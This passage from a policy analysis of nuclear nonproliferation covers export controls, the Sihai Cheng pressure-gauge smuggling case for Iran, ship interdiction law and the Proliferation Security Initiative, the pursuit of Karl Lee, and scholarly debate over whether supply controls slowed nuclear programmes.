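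In 2004, a few months after Libya gave up its programme, the group added a catch-all control for unlisted goods to its guidelines. Like the condition that the Department of Trade official had attached to inverters in 1978, the control depended on the likely use of the goods. Another British official described the difficulty with any such rule in January 1979. Treating every grey-area export as suspect would penalise British industry, but accepting every reasonable-sounding explanation would let some goods reach the wrong users.

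In practice, a catch-all control depends on what the exporter knows about how the goods will be used. It can cover unlisted goods, such as the valves Iran sought for its Arak reactor. But it would have had little effect at Khan's Malaysian factory, where the staff believed Tahir's cover story, unless someone had told them the truth.

### Iran's pressure gauges

Between 1985 and 1997 Iran bought much of its centrifuge equipment in Europe, especially in Germany and Switzerland. The purchases included high-strength aluminium, vacuum pumps, welding equipment and machine tools. By 2005 it was also buying through China. Tighter European controls may have pushed it there, though Chinese factories could also make more of what it needed by then.

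In the best-documented of the Chinese purchases, a Chinese trader named Sihai Cheng sold pressure transducers, gauges that convert gas pressure into an electrical signal. Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* reconstructs the scheme from the indictment and other court papers. From 2005 Cheng sold thousands of Chinese-made valves, switches and steel bellows to an Iranian buyer, Seyed Jamili, who passed them to Eyvaz Technic, a supplier to Iran's enrichment plants. In 2007 Jamili told Cheng that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project.

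In February 2009 Jamili asked for better gauges, made either by Edwards in Britain or by MKS Instruments in Massachusetts. Eyvaz specified the MKS model number. American law required a licence to send that model to China and banned its export to Iran, so Cheng approached an employee in MKS's Shanghai sales office. The employee set up two shell companies to pose as customers. Colleagues put the names of real Chinese companies on other orders. MKS headquarters believed the paperwork and applied for export licences, which the US Commerce Department granted.

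When the gauges reached China, Cheng inspected them in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed their serial numbers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. He then sent them to Tehran in small batches. Between 2009 and 2011 he supplied 1,185 gauges, on orders worth more than $1.8 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* that Cheng also used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to raise his profits.

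The licensing system did not detect any of this. British authorities arrested Cheng in February 2014, three years after his last known order, and an American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in January 2016. Shortly before the sentencing, American prosecutors dropped the charges against his Iranian partner in a prisoner exchange, according to *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal*.

A published photograph shows Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, beside MKS gauges at the Natanz enrichment plant. It does not show who supplied them, and Cheng's scheme was not the only one at the Shanghai office. Its sales manager, Qiang Hu, pleaded guilty in a separate case to using false customer information to deliver more than $6.5 million worth of the gauges to unauthorised buyers in China.

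### Methods that recur

Control lists can't cover everything, and buyers look for goods that the lists leave out. The suppliers' group limits its dual-use list to items that matter for weapons and that governments can realistically control. It publishes the list so that exporters can follow it, but buyers can read it too. They can order a model just below the listed performance, or a material that the list does not mention, such as the aluminium that Khan's partners machined in Malaysia. The group revises its two lists to keep up, and one review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments.

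Buyers who import parts, or the tools to make them, do the sensitive work in their own country, where exporters and customs officers cannot see it. Iran's early purchases included flow-forming machines, which can shape metal into rotor tubes. This approach takes more skill than buying the finished component, so it suited Iraq, which had engineers and foreign advisers, better than Libya.

An export licence doesn't work if the buyer it names is not the real end user. The criminal complaint against Hu, summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), describes two ways of arranging this. In one, the conspirators obtained licences in the name of a front company. In the other, they used licences that the American government had issued to genuine MKS customers, then delivered the gauges to somebody else. The second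 method is harder for officials in Washington to detect, because the named company exists and has a believable use for the gauges.

Transshipment takes goods beyond the reach of the government that licensed them. Once Cheng's gauges were in Shanghai, American customs officers could no longer inspect them, and the United States depended on China to notice that they were leaving for Iran. Albright and colleagues found that networks prefer to route goods through countries with weak export controls or none, but can use almost any country as a transshipment point, known in the trade as a "turntable".

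Court records may exaggerate how often these methods fail, because they include only schemes that somebody discovered. *Illicit Trade and Sanctions Evasion in Strategic Goods* uses 66 court cases from around the world to break the crime into steps and find where suppliers or officials could intervene. Albright, Brannan and Stricker judge in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that governments still have only a limited ability to detect the trade.

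### Companies, warnings and visits

A manufacturer usually sees a suspicious enquiry before any official does. Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, is the standard example of a company that learned to act on such enquiries. It had sold to Pakistan and Iraq in the 1980s, but in the early 1990s it began turning down suspect business even when the sale was legal, and reporting odd orders to the authorities.

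Such reports are more useful when combined. An order for vacuum pumps proves little by itself, but a country that is also looking for high-frequency inverters and maraging steel is probably building centrifuges. Albright and colleagues therefore recommend watch lists of the goods that a programme needs, which officials can compare with the enquiries that many companies receive. Officials can then warn other makers, or let a sale go ahead under surveillance to identify the buyers.

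Cheng shipped the gauges to Tehran in small batches because Jamili wanted to avoid attracting the attention of their manufacturer, MKS. But a company's vigilance depends on its staff, and the MKS employees best placed to notice false orders were writing them. MKS headquarters later cooperated with the investigation, and prosecutors did not treat the company as a target.

In turn, officials often have to tell a company that its goods are meant for a weapons programme, because it has no intelligence sources of its own. Britain did this informally in 1978, when it asked other makers of inverters to stop selling to Pakistan. Such a warning can cover unlisted goods at once, without waiting for dozens of governments to amend a control list. But the government has to reveal some of what it knows, and intelligence agencies watching Khan's network were reluctant to do that.

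In an end-use check, officials visit or question the declared buyer after delivery to test whether the claims in the licence application are true. In the MKS case, officials visiting one of the shell companies would probably have found no factory, and at one of the genuine companies they would have found a factory without the gauges. The visit might well have come too late to recover anything, but Cheng kept ordering for almost two years. He admitted to 185 gauges exported in 2009, out of the eventual 1,185, so a check that found the gauges missing at the end of that year could have stopped as many as 1,000 more. However, officials cannot visit every buyer, and they need the host government's cooperation for any visit.

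### Why networks adapt

Governments introduced most of these controls after a buyer had exploited a gap. Arnold (2017), in *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, argues that this pattern will continue as long as policymakers ignore what drives brokers and front companies to adapt. He borrows the idea of resilience, the capacity to keep working under risk and uncertainty by changing. He uses it to examine which pressures and resources in and around a network protect it from disruption and which make it vulnerable. In his framework, networks adapt to controls and governments adapt to the networks' new methods.

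The MKS case fits this description well. Inside the network, Cheng and Jamili had already traded for four years when Iran decided it wanted better gauges, so Jamili could use a partner he trusted for a more difficult purchase. MKS, outside the network, had a large lawful business in China, and its real customers provided cover for the false ones. Without the American licence requirement, Cheng would have had no reason to recruit anyone in the Shanghai office. Recruiting insiders got him around the requirement, but it also created witnesses and e-mails that investigators could later find.

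Resilience can become a circular explanation if analysts call every surviving network resilient. The idea is more useful when it helps officials predict a buyer's next move. Iran had named an alternative supplier, the British manufacturer Edwards, in the same request that led Cheng to MKS, so American investigators who closed the Shanghai route would have had good reason to warn Edwards before the next order arrived. If both makers refused, Iran could still use Chinese-made parts, but it had asked for the Western gauges because it wanted higher quality.

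## What could ship searches, prosecutions and sanctions stop?

Once a shipment has left the factory on false papers, export licensing can no longer stop it. A government can still search the ship, arrest the broker or seize the payment, but only if it has legal power over the ship, broker or bank and is willing to use it. The government that discovers the shipment often has no such power and must persuade another government to act.

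### Who may stop a ship

On the high seas, only the country that registered a merchant ship, known as its flag state, normally has authority over it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Imposing a Maritime Quarantine to Enforce the Houthi Arms Embargo* (2024), a foreign navy may board without the flag state's consent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or if the ship is stateless. Carrying centrifuge parts is not one of these exceptions. The UN Security Council can also authorise navies to board without consent, but by 2024 it had done so only five times, over Southern Rhodesia, Iraq, Yugoslavia, Haiti and Libya.

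National sanctions don't add to these powers. The Lowy Institute, discussing American boardings of tankers in the campaign against Venezuela, explains that US sanctions may matter once officers are on board, but that the right to board has to come from the ship's statelessness or its flag state's consent.

A state has more authority near its own coast. In its territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles from shore, it may enforce its customs laws against passing ships. In the contiguous zone, the next 12 miles, it may stop a ship to prevent or punish a breach of those laws on its territory. Its power is greatest in port, where it can set conditions of entry and seize whatever breaks local law. Its customs officers can also open containers there, even ones that no foreign navy may search in mid-ocean.

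### The So San

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that American officials had tracked the ship since shortly after it left North Korea and apparently feared that its cargo was for Iraq. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 Scud missiles with warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, which rocket engines use to burn their fuel.

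The United States defended the boarding by arguing that the ship was stateless, since it flew no flag and its name was obscured. *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (Nikitin, 2018) reports that the North Korean registry listed no ship called the So San. But *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005) reports that Cambodia had registered the freighter and that sources disagree about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. If it was, Spain would normally have needed Cambodia's consent to board it.

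Two days after the search, Yemen wrote to Washington that it had bought the missiles for its own defence and would not pass them on. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said the United States had been entitled to stop the ship but lacked "clear authority to seize the shipment". Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. After phone calls between Vice President Dick Cheney and Yemen's president, the United States released the ship, and the missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. Yemen promised to buy no more missiles from North Korea, a promise it had already made in 2001 and August 2002.

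Washington let the cargo go partly because it lacked the legal authority to seize it, but also because Yemen was helping the United States against terrorism and, Fleischer said, posed no threat. Washington might have looked harder for a legal argument if the missiles had been going to Iraq.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the release of the So San. Ten other countries joined the United States, and by September they had agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. The US State Department's brochure *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003) lists members' commitments to search suspect ships in their own ports and waters, make suspect aircraft land for inspection, and keep traffickers from using their ports and airfields for transshipment. According to the brochure,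 members also consent "under the appropriate circumstances" when another country asks to board one of their ships. In the principles themselves, they only agree to "seriously consider" giving consent.

By 2019, 107 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative's principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. China, Pakistan and South Africa had not joined as of 2018. The initiative has no secretariat or budget of its own and creates no binding obligations. Experts from 21 of the participating states plan exercises where navies and customs services practise stopping ships, aircraft and lorries.

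The initiative created no new law, so it probably would not have changed the outcome for the So San. Nikitin leaves the question open, but one government was selling the missiles to another, and in 2002 no member could have cited a law that the sale broke. The Security Council did more than the initiative to close that gap when it banned North Korea from exporting missiles in October 2006.

The United States has dealt with the consent problem more directly, through ship-boarding agreements with individual flag states. It signed eleven between 2004 and 2010, starting with Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia, which have the three largest registries by tonnage. Many owners register their ships in such countries to save on taxes and wages or avoid regulation. An agreement typically gives the flag state two hours to refuse an American request to board. It may not cover seizure of the cargo,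 so a boarding party could still find cargo it has no authority to seize, as the Spanish sailors did.

Nikitin cites a 2012 study in which ships under these "flags of convenience" accounted for more than 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics. More than 70 per cent of all commercial ships are also registered outside their owner's country, so the registries may be no more attractive to smugglers than to other shipowners. The agreements cover much of this traffic, since four of the five flags that appeared most often in the study (Panama, Liberia, Belize and Malta) belong to countries that have signed one.

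No agreement covers government ships and aircraft, which other states cannot legally intercept. In the summer of 2002, a Pakistani C-130 military transport plane picked up missile cargo in North Korea. RUSI reports that satellites detected the loading, though Pakistan said the plane was collecting only shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The initiative could not have stopped that flight, and a state with its own transport planes can move small, valuable items such as sample centrifuges the same way.

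In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorists and private traffickers, to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also maintain effective export and border controls. These laws matter because a port can seize only cargo that breaks local law, and some countries on the smugglers' routes had few relevant laws. But the resolution does not authorise anyone to board foreign ships on the high seas, and each government still writes and enforces its own rules.

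### A disputed record

American officials often cited the seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China in October 2003 as proof that the initiative worked. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said it had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. But Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* reports that John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, called the operation "separate" and said it had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed. Wolf is credible because he supported the initiative and had nothing to gain by playing down its best-known success.

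By the end of May 2005 Rice was claiming only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action" for the seizure. But Robert Joseph, an under secretary of state, repeated the stronger claim in July 2006. He said the initiative had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments and singled out only the BBC China as an example, according to the Arms Control Association.

Governments had already carried out a similar operation without the initiative. In April 2003 a French container ship left Hamburg with 22 tonnes of high-strength aluminium tubes, suitable for centrifuge casings. The German exporter had named a company in China as the buyer, but German officials learned that the tubes were meant for North Korea. At their request, the shipping line unloaded the tubes in Egypt, about seven weeks before Bush's speech in Kraków. As with the BBC China, the government had good information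 and the shipowner cooperated.

The figures officials have given since then are hard to check. Rice spoke of 11 successful efforts in the nine months to May 2005. Joseph counted roughly two dozen between April 2005 and April 2006, and said that cooperation under the initiative had stopped goods for Iran's missile programme and equipment related to heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors use. Most of the details stayed secret. Nikitin points out that some of these shipments might have been stopped anyway, and that a rising count could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. Even a reliable count of stopped shipments would not show how many others got through.

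Stephen Rademaker, another State Department official, called counting operations a "bizarre measure of success". He thought the initiative had made life much more complicated for traffickers, whether or not a particular seizure belonged to it. This is plausible, since a smuggler who avoids a well-policed port has to pay for a longer route, but the public evidence doesn't show how often smugglers have done so. In *Putting PSI into Perspective*, Cirincione and Williams (2005) judged the initiative a good programme that officials had "puffed up out of proportion", and a useful extension of export controls. That still looks about right, since twenty years after the BBC China interdiction, RUSI knew of no later one quite as significant.

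### Why most stops happen in port

Most of the later seizures that became public took place where a state had clear authority over the ship. In May 2012 South Korean officials stopped a Chinese ship in Busan and seized 445 graphite cylinders that were usable in missiles and bound for Syria. The shipping papers listed them as lead piping, according to PortNews' *Suspected North Korea missile parts seized en route to Syria in May* (2012). In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship at the entrance to its canal and found undeclared missile-shaped objects under a cargo of Cuban sugar. Kriel (2013) reports that the captain tried to cut his own throat during the standoff.

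In port, officials can use any breach of local law as a reason to act against a suspect ship. Nikitin compares the method to a police officer pulling over a suspect's car for a broken tail-light. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of a customs violation, which gives officials grounds to stop a ship and then seize its cargo. The Suez Canal's many rules also give the authorities opportunities to delay a ship and find a reason to board.

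Container ships can also be hard to search at sea, because the suspect box may be at the bottom of a stack and only a port has the cranes to reach it. Sailors could find the missiles on the So San by hand because it was a freighter whose crew had hidden them under sacks.

Officials also need to know which container to open, as they did with the BBC China. In Busan the shipping papers falsely described the cargo as lead piping, so a clerk who checked only the papers would have missed it. Ports handle far too many containers for officers to search them all, and random checks would rarely find a few hundred gauges or valves. Port searches are therefore mostly useful after an intelligence agency or an alert supplier has flagged a shipment.

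Since 2025 the United States has also taken cargo for Iran by force. That November, its special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka that was carrying dual-use goods from China. Faucon and Seligman (2025) reported in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* that the goods were for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. Ward reported in *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China* that the Americans destroyed the cargo and let the ship sail on.

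The United States claimed wider powers to search ships after it and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. The US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports on 13 April. Three days later, according to Lloyd's List, the US military claimed the right to search ships for contraband anywhere outside neutral waters. Contraband means goods that are going to an enemy and could help it fight. The Signal's *US broadens Iran blockade to allow boarding, seizure of ships worldwide* (2026) reports that the US definition included machinery and electronics if officials judged that they supported Iran's military or war economy.

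These rules cover many of the dual-use goods that export controls miss, and they don't require the flag state's consent. But they are part of the law of war, so a government cannot use them against a procurement network in peacetime. AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean* reports that by early June American forces had turned back scores of ships and fired on six that refused to comply. Even then, when American forces boarded the tanker Davina far from Iran, they described it as stateless, which is a peacetime ground for boarding. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* notes that this ground is valid only if the ship actually has no nationality.

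### The pursuit of Karl Lee

A government can also go after the people who arrange the shipments. Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman better known as Karl Lee, sold Iran goods mainly for missiles, including graphite, gyroscopes and high-strength steel. American agencies pursued him for nearly two decades. In *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, Arnold and Salisbury (2023) rank his trade second only to Khan's in scale.

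Lee started as a middleman in the port city of Dalian, with a company named LIMMT. The US State Department put LIMMT on a sanctions list in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). About two years later, American officials in Beijing urged the Chinese government to act against Lee. In April 2009, the Manhattan district attorney charged him with 118 counts of misusing New York banks to supply Iran's nuclear and missile programmes (Krzyzaniak, *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, 2023). The US government sanctioned him personally the same day. Lee and his associates were still doing business in New York in 2011, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*.

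In April 2014, US federal prosecutors announced new charges against Li Fangwei and seized $6.8 million. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, and the FBI issued a wanted poster with the only known photograph of him. RFE/RL reported that the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the charges and objected to the United States applying its own law to Chinese companies.

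In *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, Liu (2018) used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to show that Lee, his family and his associates still ran companies exporting dual-use goods to Iran and its neighbours.

Lee seems to have gone to prison in China in 2019, though the evidence is circumstantial. A neighbour told the makers of a German documentary that he was in jail, and his elder brother said he could not reach him. American officials who had often spoken about Lee stopped doing so around that time. Arnold and Salisbury think the Trump administration and the Chinese government probably made a secret deal.

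His network appears to have survived him. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, over a scheme to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a heat-resistant material used in rocket nozzles. They allege it ran from March 2019 to September 2022 through Sinotech Dalian, a Lee company under American sanctions since 2014. A film crew that entered the company's factory in August 2021 found rusted machinery and nobody there. But Lee's younger brother, who owns 76 per cent of the company, said it was still running, and a satellite image from that October shows a lorry beside the warehouse.

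### What each measure achieved

Designation made it harder for Lee to trade under his own name, so he used front companies, which he could set up faster than officials could identify them. Washington added eight "entities" to its sanctions list in 2014, but Chinese databases suggested that only four were separate companies. To conceal his role, Lee had to deceive banks, and the New York prosecutors based their case on that deception.

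The indictments made foreign travel dangerous for Lee, but he could run his factories and meet his suppliers without leaving China, and the charges never brought him before an American judge. The reward and the poster drew attention to a man who had depended on obscurity, but Arnold and Salisbury do not credit either with putting him in prison.

The forfeiture cost Lee the most. He kept his money in Chinese banks, but those banks held accounts at American banks, called correspondent accounts, to handle payments in dollars. US law allowed the government to take the money from those accounts without China's cooperation.

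But prosecutors have rarely used this power. The only other cases that Arnold and Salisbury know of concern Chinese front companies working for North Korea. A target has to be important enough to justify a seizure and small enough that the seizure won't disrupt trade or provoke retaliation against American companies. The method also works only on money that passes through a bank with an account in the United States. The two transfers described in the charges against Qiao, in 2020 and 2021, were only several thousand dollars each. The graphite business may have been small by then, or most of the money may have been moving by other routes.

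Together these measures made Lee poorer and disrupted some of his trade over more than ten years. They may also have shown Beijing how much Washington wanted him, which would have made him useful to Beijing in a negotiation. China could give him up and lose fairly little, because he worked for Iran. Arnold and Salisbury doubt that China or Russia would give up an agent who was buying for its own programme.

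### Brokers who travel

Sihai Cheng, the trader who sent the pressure gauges to Iran, was in much the same business as Lee, and American police could not arrest him in his own country either. But Cheng went to Britain, which arrested him and extradited him to the United States. American prosecutors brought their new charges against Lee two months after Cheng's arrest, but Lee was careful about travel, and they never got him to court.

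American investigators sometimes run a sting instead of waiting for a suspect to make such a mistake. An undercover agent might pose as a supplier and offer the goods a broker is looking for. While they negotiate, the agent can record what the broker says about the real buyer and the need for false papers. These recordings can prove that the broker knew where the goods were going, something prosecutors struggled to show against Khan's partners. The agent may then suggest meeting in a friendly country whose police can arrest the broker, a tactic Arnold and Salisbury call a lure. They add that covert operations could set procurement agents against one another or slip compromised equipment into their supply chains.

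Even a successful prosecution may leave some of the group at large. In 2012 American prosecutors charged people connected with ARC Electronics with selling more than $30 million worth of microchips to Russian military and intelligence users. Several went to prison, but in 2023 the FBI still listed three others as wanted.

Arrests abroad can also bring reprisals. China regards such cases as American overreach and has sometimes responded with what Arnold and Salisbury call "hostage diplomacy". Governments bargain over brokers too. A prisoner exchange covered Cheng's Iranian partner, and if Arnold and Salisbury are right about the secret deal, China jailed Lee as part of another bargain.

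## Did supply controls slow nuclear programmes?

Export controls, ship searches and prosecutions can hold back a nuclear programme only if it needs foreign goods. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former science adviser at the US State Department, thinks most states stopped needing them decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. If he is right, even a perfectly enforced embargo would stop only the states that chose to import.

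### Kemp's twenty countries

Policymakers tend to draw their lessons from the latest case, which after 2003 was Khan's network. Kemp thought this exaggerated the importance of smuggling, so he studied all the countries that had acquired centrifuges. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. In his chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Sokolski (2014), he reports that 17 of twenty countries started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict, and that 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons.

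In summarising the study, MIT News and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) mention 21 programmes, but Kemp's abstract and chapter count 20 countries, which are listed in a note to the chapter. The extra programme may be Syria's, which ended at an early stage and is not on the list, or one country may have had two programmes. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 countries managed without help, but Kemp counts 14.

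These differences hardly affect the argument. A bigger problem is that some of the twenty are doubtful successes. They include Libya, whose programme Kemp himself says was never successful, and Sweden, which gave up without a working prototype.

The simple centrifuge comes from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped to perfect it by 1953. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it in the United States under a government contract, and the US government released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. The government then persuaded other Western governments to classify their centrifuge research, but Zippe's reports were already public, and almost all the programmes that followed, from Israel's to Brazil's, started from them.

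Kemp estimates that developing centrifuges took little effort. The American and British teams that began in 1960 had at most 15 technical staff and the kind of tools a college workshop might have today. They had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Across all the programmes with known dates, that stage took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. Britain hired unskilled workers ("milkmen") to make parts for its pilot plant. It drove its first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers instead of the frequency converters that Pakistan later had to hunt for.

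In 1959 a German company offered a centrifuge of this type for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 prices. At that price, the roughly 5,000 machines needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would cost about $9 million. Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that the whole plant could cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about technology and more about why states want the bomb. A state that fears attack might accept a security guarantee, and one that wants prestige might lose interest if the nuclear powers reduced their arsenals. He would still keep export controls. Nextgov reports that he thinks they help restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

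### Why states still bought abroad

States seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone, according to an older view that Carnegie (2010) expressed when introducing a discussion with two experts on nuclear suppliers. Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya had started their own centrifuge work before they found outside help. But all four then chose to buy help, at considerable expense and risk, so their engineers can't have found the work easy.

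Pakistan and Khan's customers may have chosen badly in relying on his stolen drawings. The drawings showed an advanced centrifuge that was hard to make, and they lacked key manufacturing specifications. Kemp thinks they probably slowed Pakistan down, and Khan's customers received designs with the same faults. According to Kemp's chapter, Iran's first model should have produced 2.5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year but managed only 0.6 to 1.0. A German centrifuge had already achieved about 0.9 in 1959. Only Iraq and South Africa received foreign help that was sound and early enough to speed them up, and it came from experienced German engineers.

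Kemp's averages may also be too optimistic for a country under embargo. Many of his twenty countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, were industrial, had civilian aims and could buy openly. Sweden's radiation safety authority, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, found that the Swedish project was strictly civilian and involved companies, universities and several government agencies. The project failed even in those conditions, so a poorer country buying through front companies could fail too.

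The 25 months also cover only the design of a centrifuge. Kemp calls building a plant a larger but technically easier task. Yet Pakistan's first cascades all failed within months, and Iran was still smuggling in pressure gauges in 2009. Controls on such equipment can slow that stage even if a country makes all its own centrifuges.

### Controls or bad management?

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues that supply controls lengthened nuclear programmes, as a secondary effect of measures meant mainly to prevent proliferation. Such delays could arise because a barred buyer has to find a broker, pay extra and wait, and may then receive the wrong part with no way to complain to the manufacturer. A buyer that makes the part itself has to solve problems that an ordinary customer would leave to the supplier.

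Kemp accepts some of this. He writes that foreign governments used their early knowledge of the Pakistani and Iranian programmes to obstruct purchases and delay both, although neither country gave up.

The dates partly fit Koch's argument. Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975, and by about 1983 Pakistan could make enough uranium for one bomb every two years. It had done most of its buying before the main controls existed. Iran began in 1985 and had no plant until the early 2000s, after supplier countries had controlled dual-use goods for a decade. Iran took roughly twice as long, but it was at war with Iraq until 1988 and was working from Khan's defective design. The gap of about eight years is therefore better read as an upper limit on the delay that controls caused than as an estimate of it.

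Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear programmes in recent decades have been slow mainly because rulers managed their scientists badly. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to interfere in technical decisions, demand quick results and reward loyalty over competence. Scientists then lose the freedom and motivation to do careful work.

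Libya fits this account best. It had money and a willing supplier for years, but it never had a working centrifuge plant. Kemp attributes the failure largely to its inability to organise a stable development programme. He told MIT News that the hard part of building centrifuges today is knowing how to run research and development, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked that knowledge.

He added that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse, which suggests that Koch and Hymans may both be right. Controls force engineers to work out for themselves why a rotor keeps breaking, and a badly run laboratory is especially poor at that. If both are right, we can't sensibly separate the delay caused by the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the delay caused by Iran's own managers. A fair test would compare a well-run programme under a strict embargo with a badly run one that could buy freely,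 but there are too few programmes for that.

### The programmes that never began

A history of nuclear programmes leaves out governments that considered the cost and never started. Kemp criticises other analysts for generalising from the latest smuggling cases, but his own sample consists of countries that went ahead with centrifuges. It can show that controls failed to stop those countries, but it offers little evidence of how many others they deterred.

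There is some reason to think that many states were deterred from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build them. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk magazine. He thinks most states decided that the bomb's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and that treaties, export controls and the threat of force had added to the drawbacks.

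A government deciding whether it wants a bomb will consider how long the work would take and what might happen if someone found out. Export controls affect both, so they can reduce demand for a bomb even when they could not have stopped a determined buyer. This blurs Kemp's distinction between technology and motives.

Nicholas Miller has tested a version of this argument on sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. Countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, so they no longer started weapons programmes. The countries that still did were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions failed to stop them and the policy looked useless.

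Miller supports this with global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. On his argument, counting only the programmes that sanctions halted would underrate sanctions, because it leaves out the programmes that the threat of them deterred. But the effect of the threat is hard to isolate, because countries that depended on American protection had less need for a bomb as well as more to lose by building one. His evidence is also about sanctions, so it supports export controls only by analogy.

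Ariel Petrovics found that threatening sanctions has rarely changed the course of a nuclear programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*, an interview with her co-editor Stephen Herzog. Miller also finds that sanctions don't stop existing programmes. The finding that failed threats against Iran and North Korea seem to have damaged American credibility elsewhere is harder to reconcile with his argument, because the deterrence he describes works only if governments believe the threat. Washington had already shown in the 1980s, when it resumed aid to Pakistan, that it would overlook a bomb programme if it needed the country badly enough.

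### What happened in the time gained

Export controls alone have mostly delayed nuclear programmes rather than stopped them. A delayed state still gets the weapon eventually unless something else intervenes, so the value of the controls depends on what governments do with the extra years.

Supply controls delayed Libya's programme long enough that Gaddafi traded it away before it could produce anything. War interrupted Iraq's programme several years before its first centrifuge cascade was due to run, but controls deserve little credit there because Iraq had bought so freely in Europe.

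In North Korea, the time gained was wasted. In 1994 it responded to an offer of aid and assurances that the United States would not attack it. But the agreement did not, in Kemp's view, address its underlying reasons for wanting a bomb, and the weapons programme later re-emerged. With Iran, export controls helped to make time for diplomacy, and the great powers reached an agreement in July 2015, but only after Iran had acquired some 19,000 centrifuges. The controls couldn't make that agreement last, and the United States withdrew in May 2018.

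### Unintended costs

Daniel Salisbury's chapter in *Atomic Backfires* (December 2025), edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, examines the drawbacks of supply controls for the countries that impose them. According to Herzog's summary for the Belfer Center, controls can push a state to make the goods at home, become better at smuggling, or turn to suppliers who ask fewer questions. Broad restrictions can also drive potential partners of the United States towards Russia and China.

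American pressure on foreign brokers has a similar drawback. Arnold and Salisbury (2019) found in *Going it Alone* that this pressure can disrupt networks hiding abroad but gives other governments less reason to enforce Resolution 1540 themselves. A port authority that expects the FBI to deal with a smuggler may not train its own inspectors.

"Backfire" is too strong a word for some of this. Moraes, in *Quando a política nuclear falha*, a review of the book published in 2026, complains that its contributors use the term for outright failures, side effects and predictable drawbacks alike, and that the causes are often hard to prove. For example, if a state spends five years learning to make a valve it could have bought in a month, the controls have delayed it as intended. But it can then make as many valves as it likes without placing orders that foreign governments could see.

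### North Korea's missing imports

North Korea seems to have reached that point. Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a security consultant, searched its technical journals, research reports and patents for signs of work useful to a centrifuge programme, such as a steelworks changing its process to make a particular ultra-strong steel. There was too much material to read it all, so they used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers to identify a few factories worth closer study.

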